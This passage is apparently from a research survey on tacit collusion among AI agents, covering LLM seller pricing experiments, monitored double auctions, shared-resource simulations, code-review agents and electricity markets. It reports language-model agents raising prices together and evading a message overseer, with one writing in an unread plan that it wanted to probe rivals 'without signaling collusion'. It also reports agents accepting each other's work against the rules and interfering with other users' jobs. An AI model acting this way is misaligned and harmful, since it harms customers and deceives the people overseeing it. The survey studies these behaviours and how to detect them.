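Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers more systematically. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open-weight reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and stated a discount factor δ in each seller's instructions. They did ten runs of each kind. A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

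| Two sellers | Average price | Rise over 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient (δ = 0.95) | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted (δ = 0) | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but one cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that still learns | 1.58 | 8% |

The first three rows are what the theory of repeated games predicts, but it is less clear that the sellers were weighing future losses against immediate gains. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price, and two short-sighted sellers charged 1.05, barely above cost. Either short-sighted seller would have earned more immediately by raising its price. Patient sellers told to avoid collusion also charged about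 1.04. The averages are rough, with only five runs of each kind, but the instructions seem to have cued GPT-5-mini to price very high or very low.

Fish and colleagues found that a milder instruction hardly changed prices. When they told GPT-4 sellers that profit received sooner is always preferable, prices averaged 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the instruction. But the sellers' notes mentioned price wars more often with the instruction than without it. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model write more about it.

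Hiding one seller's prices from the other reduced the average price more than making one seller short-sighted did. This suggests that high prices depended partly on each seller's ability to react to the other. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the seller without price data stayed at 1.60 while its better-informed rival settled at 1.55. But *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that when sellers saw their rivals' prices, some markets converged on the one-shot equilibrium while others approached the monopoly price. Sellers in the competitive markets also received summaries of past prices instead of full histories, so we cannot tell which of the two made the difference.

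Keppo and colleagues say prices were low against Q-learners because a Q-learner cannot interpret a language model's attempts to signal cooperation. A simpler explanation is that each Q-learner had trained with another Q-learner, and Q-learners' high prices largely collapse against any new partner, including another Q-learner. We would need to know how the same Q-learners priced against unfamiliar Q-learners to separate the two explanations. Language models can also do well against simpler programs. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, they earned high profits against learning algorithms, and they kept prices up against simple undercutting rules by setting a high price for the rule to follow.

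Keppo and colleagues also tested markets with up to five patient sellers. They compared every average price with 1.47, the equilibrium price for two sellers. That price falls as sellers are added, so the table below uses the equilibrium price that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

| Patient sellers | Average price | One-shot equilibrium price | Rise over equilibrium | Periods until prices settled |
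|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| Three | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| Four | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| Five | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | Not within 1,000 |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price for a three-seller market, which is also 2.00. In the last period, five sellers each charged at least 15% more than their competitive price. The lowest of their prices was only 3% above 1.47, but that is not the competitive price for five sellers. Adding sellers clearly made it harder for prices to settle, but did much less to bring them down to the competitive level.

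### Four models in one market

Sellers in a real market may use models from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets of four sellers using the cheapest current model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Each market had four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of all four. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods. The one-shot equilibrium price for four sellers is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

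Markets of four Claude sellers averaged 79% on Calvano and colleagues' profit scale, where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level. Gemini markets averaged 72%, DeepSeek 24% and GPT −15%. The GPT sellers scored below zero because their prices were too high, not because they were competing. They charged 2.62 on average, which drove away so many customers that profits fell below the competitive level.

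Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 in every run, and every Claude seller at 2.50, although none had any information about demand. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. Any of them could have earned more by cutting its price, but in their notes they described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave.

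### Does it help to share a model?

Two sellers that run the same model might coordinate because each can predict its copy. A Σ of matched pairs would represent this in the logic, but only if the sellers know they share a model, and neither Lee's instructions nor those of Fish and colleagues include this information. A seller could still benefit from sharing a model without knowing it, because if it asked itself what a sensible rival would do, it would probably reach the same answer as its copy.

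If this helps sellers coordinate, a mixed market should do worse than the average of the single-model markets for the models in it. Lee compared profits this way. The last two columns show the same comparison for prices, using Lee's averages.

| Models in the market | Profit when mixed | Average profit of single-model markets | Price when mixed | Average price of single-model markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
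| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% | 1.55 | 2.27 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% | 1.55 | 2.07 |
| All four | 2% | 40% | 1.41 | 2.08 |

Mixing models raised profits in three of the six pairings and lowered them in the other three, but none of these differences is statistically significant after Lee corrects for the number of tests. Only the market with all four models had significantly lower profits, and only on one of two tests.

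Prices seem to support the idea more, because every mixed market had lower prices than the average of its single-model markets, though the difference was only two cents for Gemini and Claude. That pair earned more when mixed because Claude's lower opening price kept the market from getting stuck at 3.00.

But the pricing habits of each model could explain the lower prices just as well. A seller that opens low or undercuts often will pull the others' prices down whatever model they run. In the first 30 periods, DeepSeek sellers cut their price 63% of the time after a rival newly undercut them. The GPT averages are also a misleading baseline, since four GPT sellers drift far above the monopoly price and a partner with steadier prices would bring their prices back down. Habits can also look like successful prediction. Four Gemini sellers charge exactly the same price in the first period, which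 requires no prediction.

Other comparisons of this kind run into similar problems:

- Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) with pairs of sellers that chose quantities. Pairs from different companies colluded about as much as pairs that shared a model. This counts against a large advantage for copies, at least in that market.
- Keppo and colleagues paired their model with a smaller version of it, which has 14 billion parameters. Prices averaged 1.78, almost the same as for two copies of the larger model, but took 458 periods to settle instead of 195. The delay might mean that the two found each other harder to predict. It might equally be a habit of the smaller model, which changed its price more often in the run they describe. They did not test two copies of the smaller model.

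A cleaner experiment, which none of these studies ran, would keep the models the same and change only what the sellers are told about each other. Two copies of one model could be told in some runs that they are copies and in others that their rival is a different model. If prices were higher in the first case, the model's general habits could not explain the difference.

### Predicting, responding and saying so

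A seller's written reasoning could support three claims: that the seller predicts what its partner will do, that its own price depends on what the partner does, and that it says so. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a seller using the copy-the-rival strategy bases its price entirely on its partner's last price, without predicting what the partner will do.

What Lee's sellers wrote did not always match how they priced. DeepSeek sellers used a form of the word "collude" in 34% of periods, more than any other model. But half of the all-DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price, and the sellers described this as tacit collusion too. GPT sellers used the word in 0.1% of periods and hardly ever wrote about cooperation, but they still responded to their rivals' prices. After period 30, they changed their price in 23% of periods, but when a rival had newly undercut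 them, they cut it 30% of the time.

Claude and Gemini sellers wrote about cooperation or coordination in about half of all periods, but they seldom enforced it once prices had settled. After a new undercut, Gemini sellers cut their price in the next period 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. These rates were higher than usual for them, since they rarely changed prices by then, but most undercuts still drew no immediate response. DeepSeek sellers profited from this. In markets with two DeepSeek and two Gemini sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged an average of 1.79 and the Gemini sellers 1.85, and DeepSeek reached 87% on the profit scale against Gemini's 59%. Prices in these markets stayed high even though sellers could undercut with little consequence.

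A seller may therefore be wrong about its rivals. Suppose it keeps its price high because it expects any cut to start a price war, but its rivals would in fact do nothing. Its notes would be good evidence that it believes this, but the belief is false, so it does not count as knowledge in the logic.

A seller's notes are evidence of its beliefs only if they influence its prices or reflect whatever does. Fish and colleagues tested whether notes influence prices. Of the 88,419 sentences in their sellers' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then went back to periods 2 to 13 of every run, replaced a seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it set its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted a plan to undercut instead, prices fell by 0.038. Erasing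 the other notes cannot explain both the rise and the fall, so the inserted sentences must have affected prices.

This establishes that the sellers act on their notes. It is weaker evidence that fear of price wars kept prices high in the original runs, where fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned price wars. A seller that follows its notes would raise its price after reading a warning about price wars even if it had never worried about them before. Fish and colleagues reply that the warning had a smaller effect on sellers with the profit prompt. This suggests to them that these sellers were already inclined to avoid price wars but didn't write it down. That may be right, but then the notes omit one of the main reasons for the prices.

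Asking a model about its intentions is even less informative. GPT-4 answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers.

### Scoring coordination in an auction

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) scored sellers' reasoning. In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices, and the market matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded for 30 rounds in each auction. Each lot cost sellers $80 and was worth $100 to buyers, so the competitive price was $90.

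In every round, each seller wrote a reflection on earlier rounds, a plan for its price, a short memory and an updated strategy. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, checked these for signs of intent to coordinate with other sellers to distort the outcome. It gave a score from 1 (little or no coordination) to 4 (a lot), classified any coordination as overt, tacit or both, and quoted the phrases it relied on. In most of the auctions, sellers could also send one another messages, but Agrawal and colleagues withheld these from GPT-4.1 mini because they wanted to know how much intent was detectable from the written reasoning alone.

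To check the scores, they had the model judge 500 rounds ten times each. The repeated scores agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.95, where 1 is complete agreement. This rules out random scoring, but not a consistent mistake, such as treating every mention of price stability as coordination. They did not compare the scores with human judgements. Leaving out the messages also did not remove their influence, since sellers could refer to them in their other notes. One wrote in its strategy notes that messages among the sellers confirmed "a unified front".

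Sellers that could not send messages still showed some coordination in their reasoning, but after the first ten rounds their asking prices were not above the competitive level. An observer who relied on the reasoning scores would therefore have suspected collusion, even though trades averaged $87.71, below the competitive price.

The scores also rose sharply, and trade prices rose to about $96, when a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that did not maintain healthy margins. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that, even without collusion, this pressure may have made each seller reluctant to lower its prices.

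In the auctions, trades averaged $91.44 when all five sellers ran GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all five ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 when three ran GPT-4.1 and two ran Claude. The mixed group's average fell between the other two, as we would expect if each model priced as it did in the same-model auctions, but the differences are small compared with the variation between auctions.

### Comparing stated causes with actual ones

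Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, asked whether sellers correctly describe what drives their prices. They ran nine models in two-seller markets and eight of those models in three-seller markets, for 300 rounds. All sellers in a market used the same model and wrote their reasoning before setting a price.

For two sellers, the comparison works as follows:

1. Another model reads the reasoning and lists every causal claim in it, such as that the rival's price affects the seller's own price. Lee and Park keep the claims that appear in at least five rounds.
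2. They look for causes in the record of prices, sales and profits. Their main test is Granger causality: one series counts as a cause of another if its past values improve predictions that already use the other's own past.
3. They compare the two sets of causal links and calculate a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when more of the links match and point in the same direction.

They also compared each seller's stated intent with its actual intent. They used keywords in the seller's reasoning to classify its stated intent in each round as cooperative, competitive or neutral. They classified its actual intent as cooperative if its price was clearly above the rival's last price, competitive if clearly below, and neutral otherwise. The gap between the two is 0 if the seller's words fall into each category as often as its prices do, and is at most 1.

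| Model, two-seller market | Profit scale | Match between stated and actual causes | Gap between stated and actual intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −113% | 0.70 | 0.41 |

Across all nine models, profits had no significant relationship with how well the stated causes of prices matched the actual ones. GPT-5's stated causes were the most accurate, and it still earned supracompetitive profits. The two Claude models stated cooperative intentions and, by this measure, priced accordingly.

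Accurate reasoning can accompany high prices. A seller might write that its rival's price affects its own price and that its own price affects its profit. Both claims can be true, and they would be equally true of a seller that competes. The score measures whether a seller correctly identifies what its price depends on, but collusion also depends on how the price responds and the purpose of that response. In a particularly clear case, Mistral 7B described the causes well and earned somewhat more than the competitive profit, yet Lee and Park found no cooperative language in any of its reasoning.

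The measure of intent also has problems. Two sellers that both hold the monopoly price count as neutral, because neither charges more than the other. A seller that punishes a rival's undercutting by setting an even lower price counts as competitive, although the punishment may be what sustains the collusion.

The score for causes may also underrate the most successful colluders, because steady prices don't show how sellers would respond to each other's price changes. A grim seller that had only ever seen High prices could truthfully write "I would respond to a price cut", but Granger causality could not confirm it. Something like this may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one market of three sellers, its prices reached a near-monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. In a run that Lee and Park examine in detail, its sellers wrote about all of their rivals, but Granger causality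 found only one of six possible links in their prices. The sellers may have been ignoring their rivals despite what they wrote, or their rivals may have given them little to respond to.

Lee and Park suggest presenting a seller with hypothetical actions by its competitors to see whether its stated reasoning still holds. Like a forced deviation on a copy, this would test the claim that the seller's price depends on its partner's conduct. To test whether the seller can predict its partner, one could ask it to forecast the partner's response to a price cut, then force the cut and see what the partner does. Lee and Park warn that a seller might recognise such a probe and change its reasoning.

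### When sellers can talk

Sellers can reach an understanding through messages, but not through private notes that their rivals never see. When Agrawal and colleagues allowed each seller to send the others one message per round, the sellers' reasoning scores rose, and on average their asking prices became more alike and stayed above $90. One seller proposed in the first round, "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now". An observer who reads such a message does not have to infer from prices or private reasoning that the seller is seeking to coordinate. If the other sellers agree, the collusion is explicit.

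The sellers that could talk gave the clearest evidence of an attempt to collude, but they would have earned more without it. They traded at an average of $90.52, about $3 more than sellers that could not talk, but made a total profit of $451 instead of $613, presumably because they sold fewer lots.

Fish and colleagues mention a similar case outside auctions. In 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run vending-machine businesses. The models colluded by communicating in ways other than through prices. Fish and colleagues had ruled out such communication in their own experiment, so they suggest that collusion may be more pronounced in real markets than in their experiment.

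Monitoring the messages reduced coordination but did not end it. In some of Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, an overseer read every message, and the sellers knew this. If the overseer found a high level of collusion, all sellers were limited to five characters per message from then on. Average trade prices fell to $86.24, though some sellers kept trying to coordinate with arrows or the word "wait". Before sending a message, another seller wrote in its private plan, which the overseer did not read, that it wanted to find out what its rivals were thinking "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

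## Shared resources and joint tasks

Sellers that hold back from competing charge higher prices, which harms their customers. Agents that draw on a shared resource, such as a fishery or a network connection, hold back by taking less, which may benefit everyone. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* counts behavior as collusion only if it harms a third party. Fishing agents that deter one another from overfishing could meet every other condition in that definition without harming anyone, so they would not be colluding under it.

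### Five agents on one lake

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a simple model of a lake that holds at most 100 units of fish. Five agents fish in every round, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the limit:

next stock = min(100, 2 × (stock − total catch)).

When the lake is full, the agents can take 50 in total, or 10 each, and it will be full again in the next round. If they take only 7 each, they leave 65, which would double to 130 if the lake had room. They could take another 15 without reducing the next stock.

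A catch of 10 each is therefore conservation, while a catch of 7 each might be withholding, if the agents sell their fish and want to keep the price up. But 7 is also what each agent in the model needs per round, so they may have no use for more. In one version of the model the lake's capacity falls to 65, and even 7 each is then slightly more than the stock can sustain. A catch of 7 each therefore doesn't by itself show whether the agents are withholding fish, taking only what they need, or overfishing.

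Now suppose that each agent takes 10 in every round. Three strategies (not from the paper) would produce this record:

- A reciprocal agent takes a tenth of the stock, but takes a fifth if another agent took more than a tenth last round.
- A cautious agent takes a tenth of the stock whatever the others do.
- A limited agent takes as much as its boat can carry, which is 10.

As with steady prices, an observer could not learn which strategy the agents use just by waiting. A forced deviation is also harder to interpret here than in the two-price market, because overfishing lowers the stock, and an agent that ignores the others may still respond to the stock. The observer therefore needs to compare two runs. In one, we force one agent to take 20, which leaves 40 fish and a stock of 80 in the next round. In the other, every agent takes 10 but disease kills another 10 fish, so the next stock is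 again 80.

| Strategy of the other agents | Next catch after one agent takes 20 | Next catch after the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | 16 each | 8 each |
| Cautious | 8 each | 8 each |
| Limited | 10 each | 10 each |

Only the reciprocal agents respond differently to the two events, so only their restraint depends on one another's conduct. Five limited agents would then empty the lake in three rounds, although their earlier record looked like conservation. The test assumes that agents see one another's catches. If they see only the stock, they cannot tell overfishing from disease, just as Green and Porter's firms cannot tell cheating from weak demand. A reciprocal agent would then have to respond to overfishing and disease in the same way.

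### Fishing and pasture experiments

The lake comes from GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Piatti and colleagues introduced it in 2024. According to the summary of their results in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, and most failures occurred because the models could not reason about the long-term consequences of taking too much.

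Newer experiments show how much the outcome depends on the instructions. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 games in each setting with five copies of the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which could not exchange messages. Games lasted at most 12 rounds, and the table shows the average share of those 12 rounds that the resource survived.

| What the instructions asked of each agent | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
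|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 47% | 21% | 12% |
| Predict the others and respond as well as possible | 63% | 20% | 14% |
| Work out from the shared situation how to divide the work or resource | 99% | 72% | 85% |

Yuan and colleagues argue that predicting other agents' behavior made outcomes worse, because an agent that expects others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. This may well happen, but it cannot be the main reason for the collapses, since agents that made no predictions did worse in the fishery and about as badly elsewhere.

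Agents with the third set of instructions did almost as well when they could not see what the others had taken, with the resource lasting for 82% of the rounds on average instead of 85%. These agents could not punish a particular offender, so threats probably do not explain their restraint. They resemble the cautious agents on the lake, except that they were cautious because they had all been told to divide a contested resource into shares.

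### Capacity left unused by accident

Agents can also underuse a resource without wanting to conserve or withhold it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice between two servers. When working, server A could process six jobs per round, and server B could process two. Server A started out of order and recovered after two rounds, but the status report was two rounds old, so it still listed server A as unavailable.

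In one experiment, the researchers sent every agent to B for the first two rounds, then let the agents choose in the remaining 12. With the basic instructions, or with a reminder of the rules, none of the 1,152 choices by GPT-6-Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 agents were for A, because the agents treated an outdated limit as still binding. When the instructions explained that A could recover and the report was more detailed, GPT-6-Luna agents chose A 58% of the time and Claude agents chose it 99% of the time.

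Evidence that A was working created a different problem. Ezaki and colleagues told the Claude agents that A could recover and showed them a record of a successful request there. All nine agents then chose A in all 24 runs, so six jobs succeeded and B received none. The agents could have completed eight of the nine remaining jobs by sending, for example, seven to A and two to B.

Any one of these agents would have done better choosing B, where it was certain to succeed, than A, where its chance was six in nine. But knowing the others' strategies would not have solved the problem, because if all nine had reasoned this way, they would all have chosen B, which could process only two jobs. The agents needed a reason to act differently from one another. Giving each a different number, with no instructions for using it, spread out the requests and increased the number of completed jobs in two models,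 GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

### Guessing a number together

Few experiments change how much agents think about their partners while keeping the task the same. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) did this with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

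Ten agents that always guess the same number can only reach totals that are multiples of ten, so they can't reach a target of 65. To succeed, they have to settle on different contributions without talking. Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first gave only the rules of the game, and the second added a persona for each agent, with a name, an occupation and personality traits. The third added to the second by asking each agent to consider the others' likely choices and the possible effect on the group's result.

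To measure coordination, Riedl used synergy, which is information that two sources provide together but neither provides alone. The honest encrypter described earlier is an extreme case, because with a random key, the secret follows from the key and the bit on the channel together but not from either alone. For two agents i and j, the information that their current guesses give about their next pair of guesses divides into four parts:

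total information = unique to i + unique to j + redundant + synergy.

The redundant part is the information that either guess provides on its own. Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess, sorted the results into two groups by size, and took the median synergy over all pairs of agents. He then compared this median with results from data shuffled to break the connections between agents. He also measured how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error.

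Synergy exceeded the level expected by chance under all three sets of instructions, so it does not require an instruction to think about others. Only when agents had this instruction did the guesses of three agents predict the group's next error. Agents in these groups also differed more consistently from one another. But success rates did not differ significantly across the three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, although groups with more of both did better.

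The groups differed only in their instructions, so the instruction to think about others changed how the guesses fitted together. This does not show that the agents predicted one another accurately, because the measures use only their guesses. The instruction also drew attention to the group's outcome, which may have had a separate effect.

Synergy would also be a poor test for collusion, because it can only be found when behaviour varies. If two grim sellers charge High in every period, their current prices provide no information about their next ones, and all four parts of the sum are zero.

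### Replacing a partner

If an agent's conduct depends on what it has learned about a particular partner, replacing the partner should change that conduct. The Q-learners' high prices mostly collapsed when the agents met unfamiliar sellers. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) ran a similar test on language models, using a joint task instead of a market.

Two agents each check a piece of code and then decide whether to accept the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log. Messages are limited to 200 characters, which is too short for any log, so the agents can comply only by rejecting. However, they are rewarded for judging correctly whether the partner did its task properly, which usually favours accepting. Cahyono calls an episode collusive if both agents accept. Some pairs explicitly agreed to accept in their messages, so the collusion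 was not always tacit. The task has a clear baseline, because agents without any history reject.

Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted for the second time, then resumed it under different conditions. Cahyono used 15 histories for each of three models. To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory without telling either agent.

| Condition and measure | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
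|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues: both accept | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice: both accept | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice: both accept | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped: both accept | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced: both accept | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same condition: remaining agent accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Same condition: newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

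The collusion disappeared when one agent in a pair was new, because the newcomer always rejected. The remaining agent usually went on accepting, which makes it more like an always-High seller than a grim one, so the pair results alone overstate how much the collusion depended on the old partner. When Cahyono told the remaining GPT-6-Luna agents about the replacement, they still accepted 73% of the time, and none mentioned it in their reasons. The partner did have some influence, since GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents had accepted more often with their old partners (88% and 100%).

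Replacing one agent often failed to prevent further collusion while the reward continued. Within five episodes, both agents had again accepted twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. With two fresh agents, this happened in 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run, whether or not one agent had a history.

Deleting past messages from memory stopped collusion altogether in GPT-6-Luna pairs, but Gemini pairs still colluded in 45% of episodes and DeepSeek pairs colluded as before. Repairing the channel so that agents could send complete logs worked for all three models. Agents with a history of collusion then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

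These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono used only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. Persistence also depended on the task. When GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, collusion continued in only 1 of 25 episodes after a notice that the reward had stopped.

It is also unclear whether the results apply to pricing. In a small trial with two sellers, Cahyono found that new sellers set their first prices above the monopoly price. Replacing a seller therefore ended the collusion by raising prices, and the trial could not show whether competition would have returned.

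### One agent for each user

A group of agents may do badly simply because each serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single agent that serves all the users with teams in which each user has their own agent. In one of its four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers share a budget for running AI models overnight, and the budget is too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team that could exchange messages and 7% for a team that could not. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 32%, 12% and 2%.

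The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In a usage record, an agent that never acts looks the same as one that holds back for the sake of others. But when Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own, results improved for teams of every size, which suggests the problem was that no one set priorities. GPT and Qwen agents interfered with their peers by stopping or reducing other users' jobs without consent, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run.

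The single agent has everyone's information, but missing information was not the only reason the teams failed. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments for patients, some of whom gave the relevant facts over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to find appointments for these patients, at least one agent eventually had all the facts in 80% of cases. Direct messages did not reliably help. Across all the clinic runs that allowed a comparison, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them. Telling agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised success from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

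In a third setting, personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings. Other agents almost always sent the user's special request to the agent placing the order, but the request reached that agent's context before the order in only 47% to 67% of cases. When a rule blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the runs were simply repeated. An agent that seems to ignore a request may therefore not have received it yet.

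### Electricity held back from the market

In electricity markets, holding back supply can raise the price for everyone, and the profit can come in a different market from the one where supply is withheld. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) describes Italian cases, one of them only suspected, in which producers held capacity back from the day-ahead market. The system then relied more on the market for balancing services, where prices rose.

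Batteries make withholding particularly hard to recognise, because a battery that doesn't sell now may be saving energy for a time when people need it more. Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets*, point out that a conventional power station's costs depend on a publicly known fuel price, whereas the cost of using stored energy depends on what it could earn later. In their simulations, concentrating batteries among fewer owners raised the owners' revenue and reduced overall welfare, an effect of market power that requires no collusion.

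A binding limit can also produce high prices. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* trained four simulated generators in 18 versions of a market and tested the three versions that looked most informative about collusion. The generators raised their bids rather than physically withholding power. In two of the three versions, competitors responded to a forced deviation by lowering their bids and later raised them again. Competitors did not respond this way in the third version, and the paper attributes its high prices to the limited capacity of the power lines.

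The researchers then retrained the generators with very little memory and almost no weight on future profits. The punishments disappeared, but bids did not consistently fall, so the limits of the grid seem to have been partly responsible for the high prices, even in the two markets with signs of collusion. An observer who found punishment could not attribute the whole price increase to it.

Competitors may also leave their bidding to the same software, which is closer to having one agent bid for all of them. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, studied this with data from batteries in Australia. He estimated the value of each battery's stored energy and calculated what would have happened if the battery had offered more power at a lower price. During the evening peak, batteries passed up profitable sales that would have reduced the profits of other firms' batteries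 using the same software.

Eschenbaum's estimates suggest that the software weighted those firms' profits about as heavily as the owner's. He found this only where one provider's software controlled more than roughly 30% of the battery capacity priced close to the market price, and he estimates that it cost consumers about $5.5 million a year. A program that runs two batteries can take both owners' profits into account, so such restraint requires neither threats nor knowledge of another battery's strategy.

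## Tests on recorded prices and studies of real markets

Eschenbaum could tell that the batteries were passing up profitable sales because he had estimated what their stored energy was worth. Without such an estimate, a high price may result from either high costs or weak competition. Investigators who have only past records, and cannot force a price cut or test a copy of the software, need another way to tell which is the cause.

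### High costs or weak competition

The economist Timothy Bresnahan published the classic solution in 1982. Take a market in which buyers purchase 10 − P units at price P, and suppose we observe a price of 5 and sales of 5 units. At least two explanations fit:

- The sellers have no costs and act together as a monopolist. They maximise P(10 − P) by charging 5.
- The sellers compete until the price equals the cost of the last unit, and this cost rises with output. If the last of Q units costs Q, the price is again 5.

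If demand grows so that buyers purchase 14 − P units, the price rises to 7 under both explanations, so the change does not help tell them apart. Suppose instead that a substitute arrives and makes buyers more sensitive to price, so that they purchase 15 − 2P units. They still buy 5 units at a price of 5, so competing sellers have no reason to change their price. Colluding sellers now maximise P(15 − 2P) and cut their price to 3.75.

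In general, we can write the price as

P = k + mQ + λQ/b.

Here k + mQ is the cost of the last unit, b is the number of sales lost when the price rises by 1, and λ measures conduct, from 0 under perfect competition to 1 under monopoly. If b never changes, we can estimate only the sum m + λ/b from the data, so a steeply rising cost looks the same as market power. Bresnahan showed that a change in the slope of demand changes b, which lets us estimate m and λ separately.

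Modern tests usually compare complete theories of conduct. Researchers estimate demand, calculate the costs each theory implies, and reject a theory if those costs change with something that should not affect them. In the earlier numerical example, where each firm sells 10 − 2p + q units, a price of 5 implies a cost per unit of 2.5 under competition and 0 under collusion. Suppose each firm's demand grows by 3 units and both raise their price from 5 to 6.5. The implied cost rises to 3.25 under competition but stays at 0 under collusion. If we know that the cost per unit does not depend on demand or output, we can reject competition. Bresnahan tested for competition among car makers in 1987, and Aviv Nevo among breakfast cereal makers in 2001.

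Tests like these cannot distinguish two grim sellers from two always-High sellers in the two-price market. Both pairs have the same costs, demand and prices, so they also have the same λ.

### The regret audit

Hartline and colleagues developed an audit that examines one seller at a time and does not require a theory of how its rivals behave. The auditor checks whether the seller could have earned more with different prices, given the demand it faced in each round. Their measure is calibrated regret, another name for the swap regret of the simulated learners. Suppose that the seller has a constant cost of c per unit, charges p_t in round t, and would have sold x_t(p) units at any price p. A remapping σ replaces each price with another price every time the seller used it. Calibrated regret over T rounds is the average gain from the best remapping:

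R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) Σ_t [(σ(p_t) − c) x_t(σ(p_t)) − (p_t − c) x_t(p_t)].

Take the two firms that both charge 5 in every round, and assume for now that the auditor knows the demand formula. Regret then depends on the cost the auditor assumes:

| Assumed cost per unit | Most profitable price when the rival charges 5 | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 3.125 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 1.125 |
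| 2 | 4.75 | 0.125 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0 |

The auditor needs only a range that contains the seller's true cost, and uses the cost in that range that gives the lowest regret. If the cost could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the seller's regret is at least 1.125. If it could be as high as 3, the regret may be zero, and the auditor has to treat the price of 5 as competitive.

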